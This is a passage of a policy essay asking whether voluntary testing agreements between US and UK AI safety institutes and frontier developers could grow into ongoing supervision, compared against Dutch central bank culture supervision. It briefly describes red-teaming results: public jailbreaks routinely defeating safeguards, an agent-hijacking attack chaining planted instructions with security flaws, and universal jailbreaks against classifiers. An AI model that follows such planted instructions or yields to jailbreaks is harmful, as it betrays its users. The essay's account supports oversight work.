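# Could voluntary agreements between AI safety institutes and AI developers become continuing supervision?

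## What continuing supervision is, and how it differs from model testing

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United States and Britain each have one. The American body (the US centre) is part of the Commerce Department and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The British body (the UK institute) is called the AI Security Institute. Since 2024, both have tested models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, often before their public release. Neither institute can require developers to allow this testing. Developers give them access under voluntary access agreements and may stop taking part after signing one.

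Governments and developers therefore already have a working relationship, but no public body supervises the developers. Neither Congress nor Parliament has given any public body the standing powers over an AI developer that a central bank holds over a bank. To become supervision by consent, the agreements would have to cover the models and also how a company decides what to train and release and how its staff treat risk. Judging whether they could do so requires a fairly exact idea of what supervisors do day to day, and bank supervisors have written the most detailed account of that work.

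### Testing, auditing, investigating, supervising

Testing shows what a product does. When a safety institute tries to get an unreleased model to help with a cyber attack, for example, the result applies to that model with those safeguards. An auditor compares an organisation's records or processes with a standard set in advance, as an accountant does with a company's yearly accounts, and then gives an opinion.

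Investigators arrive after harm has occurred. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a manual that the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), published for fellow supervisors in 2015, describes one such case. Traders at several banks had manipulated Libor, the interest rate that served as a reference for mortgages and much else, and Rabobank paid €774 million in fines. Rabobank called the traders "rotten apples in the barrel", and the banks involved fired or disciplined the people concerned. The manual argues that faulty leadership or badly chosen incentives might have made the manipulation possible, and that these would remain after the dismissals.

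Continuing supervision is standing oversight of an organisation, including how its leaders run it. The supervisor follows up its findings between one product or event and the next. For example, DNB staff examine a bank's board while the bank's figures still look healthy, and return later to see whether anything has changed. A model test cannot replace this, because a model can get a clean result even if nobody at the company could have stopped the launch after a bad one.

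A supervisor of this sort looks at governance and safety culture. In a frontier developer, governance means who decides on training, release and risk, what information they base those decisions on, and who can overrule them. DNB's web page *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* gives a wider list, from legal form and organisation chart to how commercial departments work with risk management, compliance and internal audit. Safety culture means the shared habits and incentives that decide how staff treat risk, including whether they speak up and whether anyone listens.

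Culture is the harder of the two to define. *Supervisors on Supervision*, Starling Insights' stocktake of supervisors' views, reports that participants acknowledged there is no commonly agreed definition. In the same stocktake, Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, said he was "a little bit careful to focus too much on the culture part", because the matter is ultimately behaviour, and governance affects behaviour. His caution seems right, partly because observers at a board meeting can see behaviour, such as whether the chair lets a dissenter finish, but can't see culture directly.

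### How the Dutch central bank examines a board

DNB supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds in the Netherlands. After the 2008 financial crisis, its leaders concluded that capital and liquidity rules had not stopped excessive risk-taking, and in 2010 DNB began to examine behaviour as well. Its legal basis is a general clause, Article 3:17 of the Dutch Financial Supervision Act, which requires banks to organise themselves for controlled and sound business operations. DNB interprets that duty as covering the conduct of boards. European guidelines support this interpretation by requiring non-executive directors to be ready to challenge executives.

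The staff are unusual for a central bank. Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?*, describe a founding team of four organisational psychologists, two specialists in managing change and two lawyers. They interviewed 25 people (supervisors, executives of supervised firms, and the lawyers and consultants who advise those firms), and their study is the best outside check on DNB's own account.

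An examination may start because a review of the whole sector singles out an institution, for instance one whose board has changed a great deal, or because the line supervisors, who deal with the firm from day to day, ask for help. One mid-sized institution kept breaking rules after a fine and a reorganisation of its risk management, and its supervisors told their colleagues there was something in these people's behaviour "that we can't figure out or grasp". Concerns of this kind prompted most of the examinations at the 19 banks covered by DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023).

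The team then narrows its subject to one question. Dutch firms have a management board of executives and a supervisory board of non-executives who oversee them. At one large institution, DNB could not tell which board was in charge, so it examined how well the supervisory board did its job. The team also picks one strategic decision, such as a merger or a new product, and traces how the board reached it. Before going further, the supervisors meet the chief executive and the management board in person, because they have found that a letter does little to build trust.

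The team then reads board minutes on the chosen decision, the scenario planning behind it, role descriptions, staff surveys and incentive schemes. Each board member fills in a self-assessment about leadership, communication and how the group works together. Some send back a CV, or a letter explaining that they do not understand the questions, but DNB generally insists on an answer.

Employees at all levels answer similar questions in a survey by responding to statements, such as that managers act according to the organisation's core values. An earlier DNB brochure, *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture* (2013), gives the number of statements as 30.

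Interviews are the core of the method. The supervisors talk to members of both boards and to staff, sometimes including the heads of risk, compliance and audit. They prepare questions but also pursue new topics as they arise, and they compare each person's formal role in the decision with what that person actually did. They also listen for unusual word choices. On one board everybody kept using the word "respect", so DNB's interviewers asked every member what it meant. They concluded that the directors were still being polite to one another, and rated this as a risk because it hindered plain criticism.

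Late in the process, two supervisors sit in on a board meeting and largely ignore its content. They note who speaks and for how long, whom the chair calls on, and whether decisions pass with hardly any discussion. DNB's brochure also suggests watching the staff canteen and the drinks dispenser. One meeting is not enough to support a conclusion, and the supervisors use it to strengthen or correct a view they already have.

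Each interviewer first sorts their own material, and the team accepts a pattern only if several instruments show it. Colleagues from outside the examination, some of them from the Netherlands' other financial supervisor, then challenge the reasoning, and do so again once the team has a final assessment. The outcome is a green, orange or red rating. Green means no intervention for now. Orange means serious risks that have usually not yet turned into major financial trouble. Red means the board cannot question its own beliefs and does not recognise its unsound behaviour. In that case, DNB stops acting as a teacher, sets short deadlines and raises the pressure, with "force if necessary".

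DNB begins its follow-up with what it calls a challenging dialogue, a face-to-face session in which supervisors present their findings to the board and say what they expect. The board designs the remedy, and DNB then monitors it. Scholten (2015), a member of the team, listed this monitoring in a set of slides as an intervention in its own right. Results vary. Conley and colleagues heard of a director who was openly angry at a report, but two years later the institution had made the proposed changes. They also heard of a return visit that found little change and lasting resentment.

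This work is labour-intensive, but its scale is not enormous. Finsia, an Australian finance-industry body, reported that the team had 13 experts and had completed 100 assessments after eight years. Findings about individual firms stay confidential, which makes people more willing to talk but means outsiders can check very little of the work.

### What the law cannot compel

DNB has statutory powers, and a bank cannot decline an examination. But most of the steps above fail if the people concerned merely comply. DNB can require a bank to hand over minutes, complete a self-assessment and send a director to an interview, but it cannot force the self-assessment to be reflective or the director to be frank. The survey depends on employees believing that an honest answer will not hurt them. DNB's supervisors write that they are usually not told "what is really going on" until insiders feel they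 can trust them. When they review how well a firm handles change, they settle the central question together with the firm to get its commitment.

The observed board meeting is the step that a bank can most easily stage. One banker told Conley and colleagues that his fellow directors had agreed to be on their best behaviour but forgot about the observers within five minutes. A chief executive remembered asking his board why they were "acting weird", and said that they settled their disagreements beforehand so that DNB would not misread them. A consultant had clients who postponed sensitive items. It is hard to say how common this is. The obvious defence is for supervisors to observe more meetings and check what they see against interviews with more junior staff.

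Even a compulsory scheme, then, relies heavily on goodwill, but the interviews give less support to the idea that supervision could work by consent alone. Some bankers thought the programme was too weak. More of them thought it had too much power, because they assumed that its findings fed into the "fit and proper" test, a separate assessment that directors must pass to take up a post. DNB's staff denied any direct link, and Conley and colleagues treat the belief as a misperception. But a lawyer who had advised many boards credited that belief with most of the programme's good effects, and said that without any sanctions "probably a lot less would have changed".

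If the lawyer is right, Dutch boards acted because they feared a sanction that the culture team was not using. That would suggest that supervisors can use a light touch, but not that they can do without the power altogether, since directors feared the test only because DNB really does run one. They had reason to fear it, as DNB reports that its examinations led to the dismissal of board members in a number of cases.

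There is little evidence that the method improves banks. DNB saw tangible progress between 2015 and 2023, including better-prepared decisions, but board decision-making and the role of the non-executives remained a problem at half of the banks. DNB was also judging banks it had coached itself, without a comparison group, in years when public opinion was pushing them in the same direction. Conley and colleagues call the tangible effect unproven and suspect that the friendly reception was partly due to Dutch business culture. The method is worth borrowing as a description of what it takes to examine an organisation, but it is weak evidence that such examinations prevent disasters.

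### Six questions

An arrangement between a safety institute and a developer can resemble supervision in some respects but not others, and six questions show which.

| Question | What a full "yes" looks like |
|---|---|
| Continuity: is contact continuing? | The supervisor deals with the developer all year, whether or not a release is near, and returns to old findings. |
| Scope: does it reach governance and culture? | The supervisor examines who decides on training and release, and whether staff who object get a hearing, as well as what the models can do. |
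| Access: can the supervisor see people and papers as well as models? | It reads board minutes and internal risk reports, interviews staff at every level in private, and attends meetings. |
| Change: can it secure a change and check it? | The developer must answer each finding by a set date, and the supervisor verifies the remedy for itself. |
| Refusal: what follows refusal or exit? | A known consequence follows, heavy enough that leaving costs the developer more than staying. |
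| Independence: is the supervisor independent and securely funded? | Neither the developer nor a politician can soften a finding, or cut the budget because of one. |

The same arrangement can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. A team based permanently at a developer has continuity, but it lacks scope if it only ever sees models. A team might read every board paper and have no way to get anything changed. The question about refusal matters more because the other answers depend on it. If a company can end access when something goes wrong, the team can count on access only when things are going well. Lost business or disapproval from competitors might be enough of a consequence for refusing, even without a legal penalty, and voluntary schemes in banking have relied on such pressures.

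DNB does well on most of the table but is weakest on scope. Several people Conley and colleagues interviewed complained that it studies the top of the firm and neglects the middle managers who, in one banker's view, really change a bank. A supervisor of AI developers that copied DNB's focus on boards could miss the research teams where people first notice that a model is misbehaving.

### Goodwill and the open door

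The best argument for supervision by agreement comes from DNB's experience. Its supervisors find that they have limited access to the informal side of a firm because the relationship is mandatory. A company that has invited its examiners has less reason to rehearse its directors, and its staff may talk sooner. An in-house lawyer complained to Conley and colleagues that DNB was turning broad principles into its own rules without democratic control. A developer that has agreed to the criteria would have little basis for that complaint.

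A voluntary agreement can also start sooner than legislation. Legislators would have to define safety culture before anyone could enforce it, and supervisors with years of practice have not managed to define it. The parties to an agreement can begin with a rough method and replace the parts that fail, much as DNB tried a numerical metric in an early pilot and dropped it. This speed matters a good deal because models change every few months.

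However, a developer can leave a voluntary agreement when it dislikes the findings, so supervision by consent would work best on the companies that need it least. Under DNB's three colours, a green firm would lose nothing by staying, and an orange one might well stay if its board could accept criticism. A red rating means that the board does not recognise the problem. Such a board would think the report mistaken and the examiners a nuisance, and without a statute it could end the supervision.

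The harm can also start long before anyone leaves the agreement. An examiner who knows that a harsh report may end the relationship has a reason to write a milder one, and outsiders would not see the difference. DNB says one advantage supervisors have over commercial advisers is that they are "free of concerns about continuing relationships" with the firms they examine. A safety institute does have that concern if its access depends on the developer's consent.

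## The US agreements with developers, August 2024 to May 2026

On 29 August 2024 the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced separate memoranda of understanding with the frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Almost everything public about the terms comes from that announcement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre, published it as *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

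The memoranda set up a framework for the centre to receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. The centre and the companies also agreed to research together how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. NIST added that the centre planned to work closely with the UK institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST mentioned no duty on a company to answer or act on that feedback.

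A search for the memoranda, including any copy released under freedom-of-information law, found only announcements. Several terms that matter for supervision therefore remain unknown, including how many days before a release the centre gets a model, which models count as "major", whether the centre may publish findings without the company's agreement, and how a company would end the arrangement.

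The memoranda probably do not oblige the companies to supply anything. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes them as not legally binding and contrasts them with SB 1047, a California bill that would have penalised violations. OpenAI and the Commerce Department call agreements of this kind "voluntary". An individual clause, such as one on confidentiality, might still be binding, but checking that would require reading the text.

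California's legislature passed SB 1047 in the same week as the announcement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson read as an indirect criticism of the bill. The timing is weak evidence of motive. But if the companies signed partly to show that legislation was unnecessary, they could become less willing to cooperate once legislation seems less likely.

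Sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The memoranda went further because they let government staff review the models, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* points out.

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Before releasing an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, Anthropic gave a pre-release version to the US centre and the UK institute. They tested it separately but compared methods and findings. They described the work in a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI 2024) and in a shorter summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

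The testers had the model for a "limited period" and did not say how many days when they described their method. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists one week for each of two later tests by the US centre, of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 a few months later. The list is only a rough guide, because miclchen used an AI model to compile it from public documents and then spot-checked the results.

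On the British side, at least, testers connected to the companies' own computers instead of receiving a copy of the model, and the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Some researchers had worried that a developer able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them.

Staff at both institutes began with a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the tests that made the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected the prompts and test environments, then ran the full set of tasks and wrote up the findings. In many tasks the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it the task and a record of its earlier steps, and the model proposed a command. The software ran the command in a sealed-off environment and returned the output. This cycle repeated until the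 model finished or reached the step limit.

The tests covered four areas. The figures in brackets are the best scores among three models already on the market, which the institutes tested for comparison.

| Area | US centre's findings | UK institute's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Well below human experts on most multiple-choice research questions, but sometimes above them when the model could use specialist software | Not published |
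| Cyber attack skills | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | Solved 36% of tasks at "apprentice" level (29%) |
| Software and AI development | Scored 57% at improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human improvement (48%) | Solved 66% of software tasks (64%) and 47% of general reasoning tasks (35%) |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks worked routinely |

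The capability results were not alarming for the time, and some of the differences mean little. In the US cyber test, for instance, the new model and the best older one differed by one challenge out of 40. The safeguard results were worse, because both teams could usually get past the version they tested.

US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release and published them on 19 November, four weeks after the release. The institutes did not pass or fail the model, and they warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release". Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to rule out all risks.

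Anthropic was therefore free to release the model unchanged, repair the safeguards first, or wait. As far as outsiders can tell, it released the model on schedule, and NIST recorded no change resulting from the tests. The release may well have been reasonable, since the institutes noted that other developers' safeguards had the same weakness and that safeguards inside a model are only one way to prevent misuse. But nobody at either institute took part in the decision, and the published findings do not show who at Anthropic read the results or how much they influenced it.

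The institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* names four federal bodies whose specialists helped the US centre: the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. This time the institutes did not report on safeguards. OpenAI had supplied an early version of the model without all the safeguards planned for release. That version also had trouble using software tools, so the testers had to build workarounds.

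The technical report on o1, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), shows how much a score depends on the set-up. The model solved 45% of the US centre's cyber challenges with ten attempts at each, but averaged 35% with one. On the UK institute's apprentice-level tasks, the report gives o1 46%, level with the best older model, while the public summary gives 36%, which would put o1 behind that model.

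OpenAI released o1 with a system card, a document describing the developer's own safety tests. In the card, OpenAI mentioned the government evaluations but left out their results. The institutes published those results 13 days after the release.

### A new name and mission in June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the centre would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that regulation had been imposed under the guise of national security and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

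The centre stayed inside NIST and continued to make voluntary agreements. Lutnick's department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department also gave it tasks that have little to do with overseeing American developers, such as assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

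Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted the view that the core mission continued under a new name.

The second view fits the testing better, since work with both companies continued and soon reached further into their products. But Carvao's reading matters more for supervision, because a body that defends American companies against foreign regulation would find it awkward to press them about how they are run. The episode also shows that a commerce secretary can redirect the centre with a single announcement.

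### What developers fixed after testing

The best-documented fix followed a month later and involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for a user. The US centre had early access to the product and then attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre's team found two unknown security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections.

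The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

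The two institutes also attacked successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block dangerous requests and answers, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. They got past the filters with disguised text and universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. In response, Anthropic redesigned parts of the system and improved particular filters. Whittaker does not separate the American testers' findings from those of the British testers.

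Both companies also describe contact that grew over time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the work began with consultations and developed into access at various stages of a model's development. OpenAI concluded, partly from its experience with the UK institute, that continuing collaboration can go deeper than one-off tests before a release. The institute's testers met OpenAI's staff roughly weekly in the summer of 2025.

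This is the best evidence that goodwill works. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated without being threatened, and a regulator using formal notices and deadlines would have struggled to get a flaw repaired in a day. The centre also found the ChatGPT Agent flaws because OpenAI let the centre's specialists keep testing after the launch, when a developer might have preferred to be left alone.

However, the companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which findings to describe. The centre's confirmation, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. If a developer had declined to fix something, the public would probably not know.

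Any sensible company would also have wanted to make these fixes. A flaw that lets a stranger impersonate customers is bad for business, and the centre had found it for free. UK AISI says its safeguards work with developers is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their security. Companies have every reason to accept such help. A finding that meant delaying a profitable launch or taking a decision away from a chief executive would be a much harder test of goodwill, and none of these accounts describes such a case.

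### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, shortly before the executive order of June 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk, a news outlet, identifies the earlier agreements as those made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The centre did not say in the announcement which clauses had changed.

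By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. If all were done after the first memoranda, that is about two a month. NIST did not break the number down by company, or report how many evaluations came before a release or led a developer to change something. The figure shows that the centre was busy and that developers kept supplying models, but it doesn't measure the centre's influence.

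According to the announcement, developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. With full safeguards, a model may refuse to help with an attack, so testers wouldn't learn how much it could help someone who got past the refusal. Handing over an unprotected version takes some trust, because a leak would be dangerous and embarrassing.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. The 2025 mission statement gave the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations and did not offer classified testing. Classified work lets testers ask models about the actual dangers. In the 2024 tests, the British team did not enter secret material into the models and, Irving told TIME, might ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

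Evaluators from other parts of government may take part. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that the centre convenes to look at AI and national security. This gives the centre a good deal of expertise beyond its own staff.

Developers still decide what to do with the test results. NIST describes the agreements as supporting information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". By May 2026, the testers had gained better access to the models, but the public terms gave them no new power over those decisions.

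### The agreements against the six questions

| Question | The US agreements up to May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Partial. Contact with OpenAI and Anthropic became regular, but it centres on models and products. No public term provides for a return to old findings. |
| Scope | Narrow. Testers examine capabilities, safeguards and product security. |
| Access | Good for models, including some without safeguards. No public term gives access to board papers or private interviews with staff. |
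| Change | By persuasion. Developers have fixed technical flaws, but no public term sets a deadline or requires a reply. |
| Refusal | No published consequence. |
| Independence | Partial. The centre has public funding, but it needs developers' consent to do its work and the commerce secretary sets its mission. |

The agreements improved most in continuity, and did so without any statute. The companies found that longer contact produced better findings, and they allowed more of it. This is some evidence that a voluntary relationship can grow.

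Even without a penalty, a developer that left would lose access to the centre's expertise. The attack on ChatGPT Agent needed specialists in both cybersecurity and machine learning, and the centre can add people with knowledge of weapons and hostile states that companies lack. A developer may also want to stay on good terms with the US government because it is a customer. MeriTalk reports recent Pentagon deals with major technology firms. The prospect of these losses might keep a company in the scheme in an ordinary year, but they look small compared with what it would lose by postponing a major model.

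The centre also had modest resources. At the start of 2025, TIME put the UK institute's budget at around ten times that of its American counterpart. A small team can run good tests with help from other agencies, but it could hardly keep staff at several developers all year, read their papers and follow up on earlier findings.

### What the terms exclude and what they leave unmentioned

The published terms rule out very little. The clearest limit is that improvements are voluntary, and the centre cannot order them. In their 2024 reports, the two institutes also said their results should not be treated as a verdict on whether a model should go on sale. But their reasons were that the tests were narrow and the methods immature, and both could change.

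The public terms do not mention board decisions, staff interviews or safety culture. A developer could fairly argue that it had agreed only to the testing of models. The centre could point to the phrases "information-sharing" and "other research" in the 2026 announcement, which are broad enough to cover a conversation about how a company decides to release a model. The full text of the agreements may already settle the question, but if it does not, neither side could settle it alone.

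Internal use of models is less clear-cut. The 2024 memoranda link access to public release, so they might never have covered a model that a developer used only for its own work. By May 2026, the centre had tested models that were still unreleased, so testing does not have to wait for a launch. But a test of such a model would not reveal which teams were using it, what they let it do unsupervised, or who had approved that. Finding that out would require documents and conversations with staff.

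The parties have shown that they can extend their agreements. They added classified testing within a year of a mission statement that mentioned only unclassified work. This gave the government better evidence about national security without exposing any of the developers' directors to criticism. Developers might be slower to share their board papers with the government, which could carry that risk.

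The centre would also need different people. NIST describes its staff as scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity, while the Dutch central bank built its team around organisational psychologists. The instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" would be another obstacle. The centre could demonstrate the weakness in ChatGPT Agent by breaking in, but it could not use a similar test to show that a company's engineers are afraid to object to a launch.

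## The US testing centre and its voluntary framework since June 2026

Either the developer or the government can leave a voluntary agreement. The government can also stay in but change the staff, budget and rules so much that the developer is in effect dealing with a different body. A Dutch bank can expect DNB to return in two years with the same legal powers, but developers have little reason to expect similar continuity from the US centre, given its recent history.

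### The order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order deals largely with defending computer systems, but its third section gave officials 60 days to create a process for testing frontier models and a voluntary framework through which developers could submit them.

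The testing process is classified and concerns a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Pentagon, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

Under the framework, a developer can ask officials whether a model still in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

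The order counts the 30 days back from when the developer shares the model with its partners, which may be well before a public launch. Press reports often describe the period as a review before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* recounts that in April Anthropic announced it would give its model Mythos to selected partners so they could harden their defences before wider release. Under the order, officials could see such a model before the partners did. The order sets no minimum period, so a developer that gave access for two days would still be taking part. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

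The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before a company can sell it. The clause prevents officials from using this section of the order to require such approval for AI models, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. Another clause leaves each department's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department soon used its own against Anthropic.

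The order is a weak basis for supervision. Officials see a model shortly before its launch, but the order has no provision for them to return afterwards, read internal documents or ask who approved the release.

The order also put other bodies ahead of the centre. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the job of building the process and the framework, and required them to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. It does not name the centre. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal relied on unnamed sources.

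A president can easily undo an executive order. The centre began under an order from President Biden that Trump later overrode, as *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) points out. The centre outlived that order, so its work evidently has some support in both parties, but its survival depended on the new administration finding a use for it.

### The framework of 3 August

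On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) describes assessments of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, in which developers take part by invitation. The 2024 tests also covered biology and safeguards, which the centre may well continue to test under its own agreements.

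Most other public details come from unnamed people briefed on the next day's White House meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model has state-of-the-art capabilities, poses national security risks and is closed, meaning its developer does not publish it for others to download and run. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

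It is unclear whether those limits apply to government employees, the developer's own staff, or both. If they apply to the developer's staff, the framework would restrict internal use of a new model for up to a month, which the published terms of the earlier agreements never did. This would be a step towards supervising how a company works, although outsiders could not check whether companies complied.

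Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This should spare testers the trouble they had with an early version of o1 in 2024. But by then a developer may have been using the model internally for months, and it will be reluctant to make large changes once a launch date is set.

The administration withheld the benchmark, the threshold and the framework from the public. The order classified the first two, which is reasonable because a developer that knew the exact tests could prepare a model for them. The framework is not classified, but a White House official told Axios that this did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Three unnamed sources told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*,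 2026).

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The administration had still not published the arrangement by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

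Secrecy weakens a voluntary scheme more than a compulsory one. A regulator with legal powers can enforce a confidential requirement, but under a voluntary scheme much of the pressure on a company comes from customers, competitors and journalists who notice when it breaks a promise. Here they do not know what the companies promised, so a developer could skip a review or cut it to a few days, and only the officials involved and perhaps a few rivals would find out.

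### Directors, money and unpublished reports

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* relays one possible explanation, that the administration disliked Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was filling in as director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

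Testing can go on despite this sort of leadership turnover, and Transformer's sources said in July that it was continuing as before. Supervision of governance would suffer more, because a developer's staff would find it hard to trust leaders at the centre who changed every few months.

The centre's budget is also very small. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer puts the year's total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The Associated Press reports that the centre's annual allocation is about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Companies are not necessarily the obstacle to a stronger centre. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and a developer may well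 prefer one competent tester to several agencies competing for the job.

In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it evaluated, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary, the pause would last while officials implemented the executive order, and the centre would keep evaluating models internally. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The framework was final by then, but in November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing. In May the Commerce Department had also removed a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explaining why.

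A developer that expects a public report, like those published in 2024, has some reason to fix a fault before the report comes out. When the results stay inside government, that pressure depends on officials reading and acting on them.

Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the administration's decisions about AI models in the early summer. The administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the model went offline. Transformer describes a struggle among people with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders.

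The American government can therefore stop a frontier model, even though its testing framework is voluntary and excludes preclearance. The officials who test models do not hold that power, and those who do can use it without a test result. A developer that watched these events could reasonably conclude that allies in the White House protect a launch better than a good evaluation does, and so have less reason to be open with examiners.

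### Closer to the White House

In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name follows Trump's instruction that the federal government use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. On 4 October he announced the task force, called the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

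Eight days later, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. Its source was an unnamed White House official, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

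In November two former government officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The accounts agree that control was moving towards the White House, but they differ on whether people would change jobs or only reporting lines. Neither contains evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

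There is a good case for the move, because the centre's evaluations had little effect on the summer's decisions and its officials might have more influence if they worked beside the people making those decisions. The White House official who spoke to The Information cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press also reports the argument that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Britain's experience offers some support for this argument. The UK institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and in Transformer's view the institute has more influence across government than the US centre does.

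This influence would depend on the people the centre had to please. Cairncross reportedly helped to stop the centre's reports and would now oversee some of its senior staff. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House could mute findings in deference to the technology industry. The White House could also emphasise a bad result when the company was out of favour. These risks would be smaller if the centre could publish without permission and its director had a secure term. Instead, its reports have stopped, and Burns lost the director's job in four days.

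### When another department penalises the company

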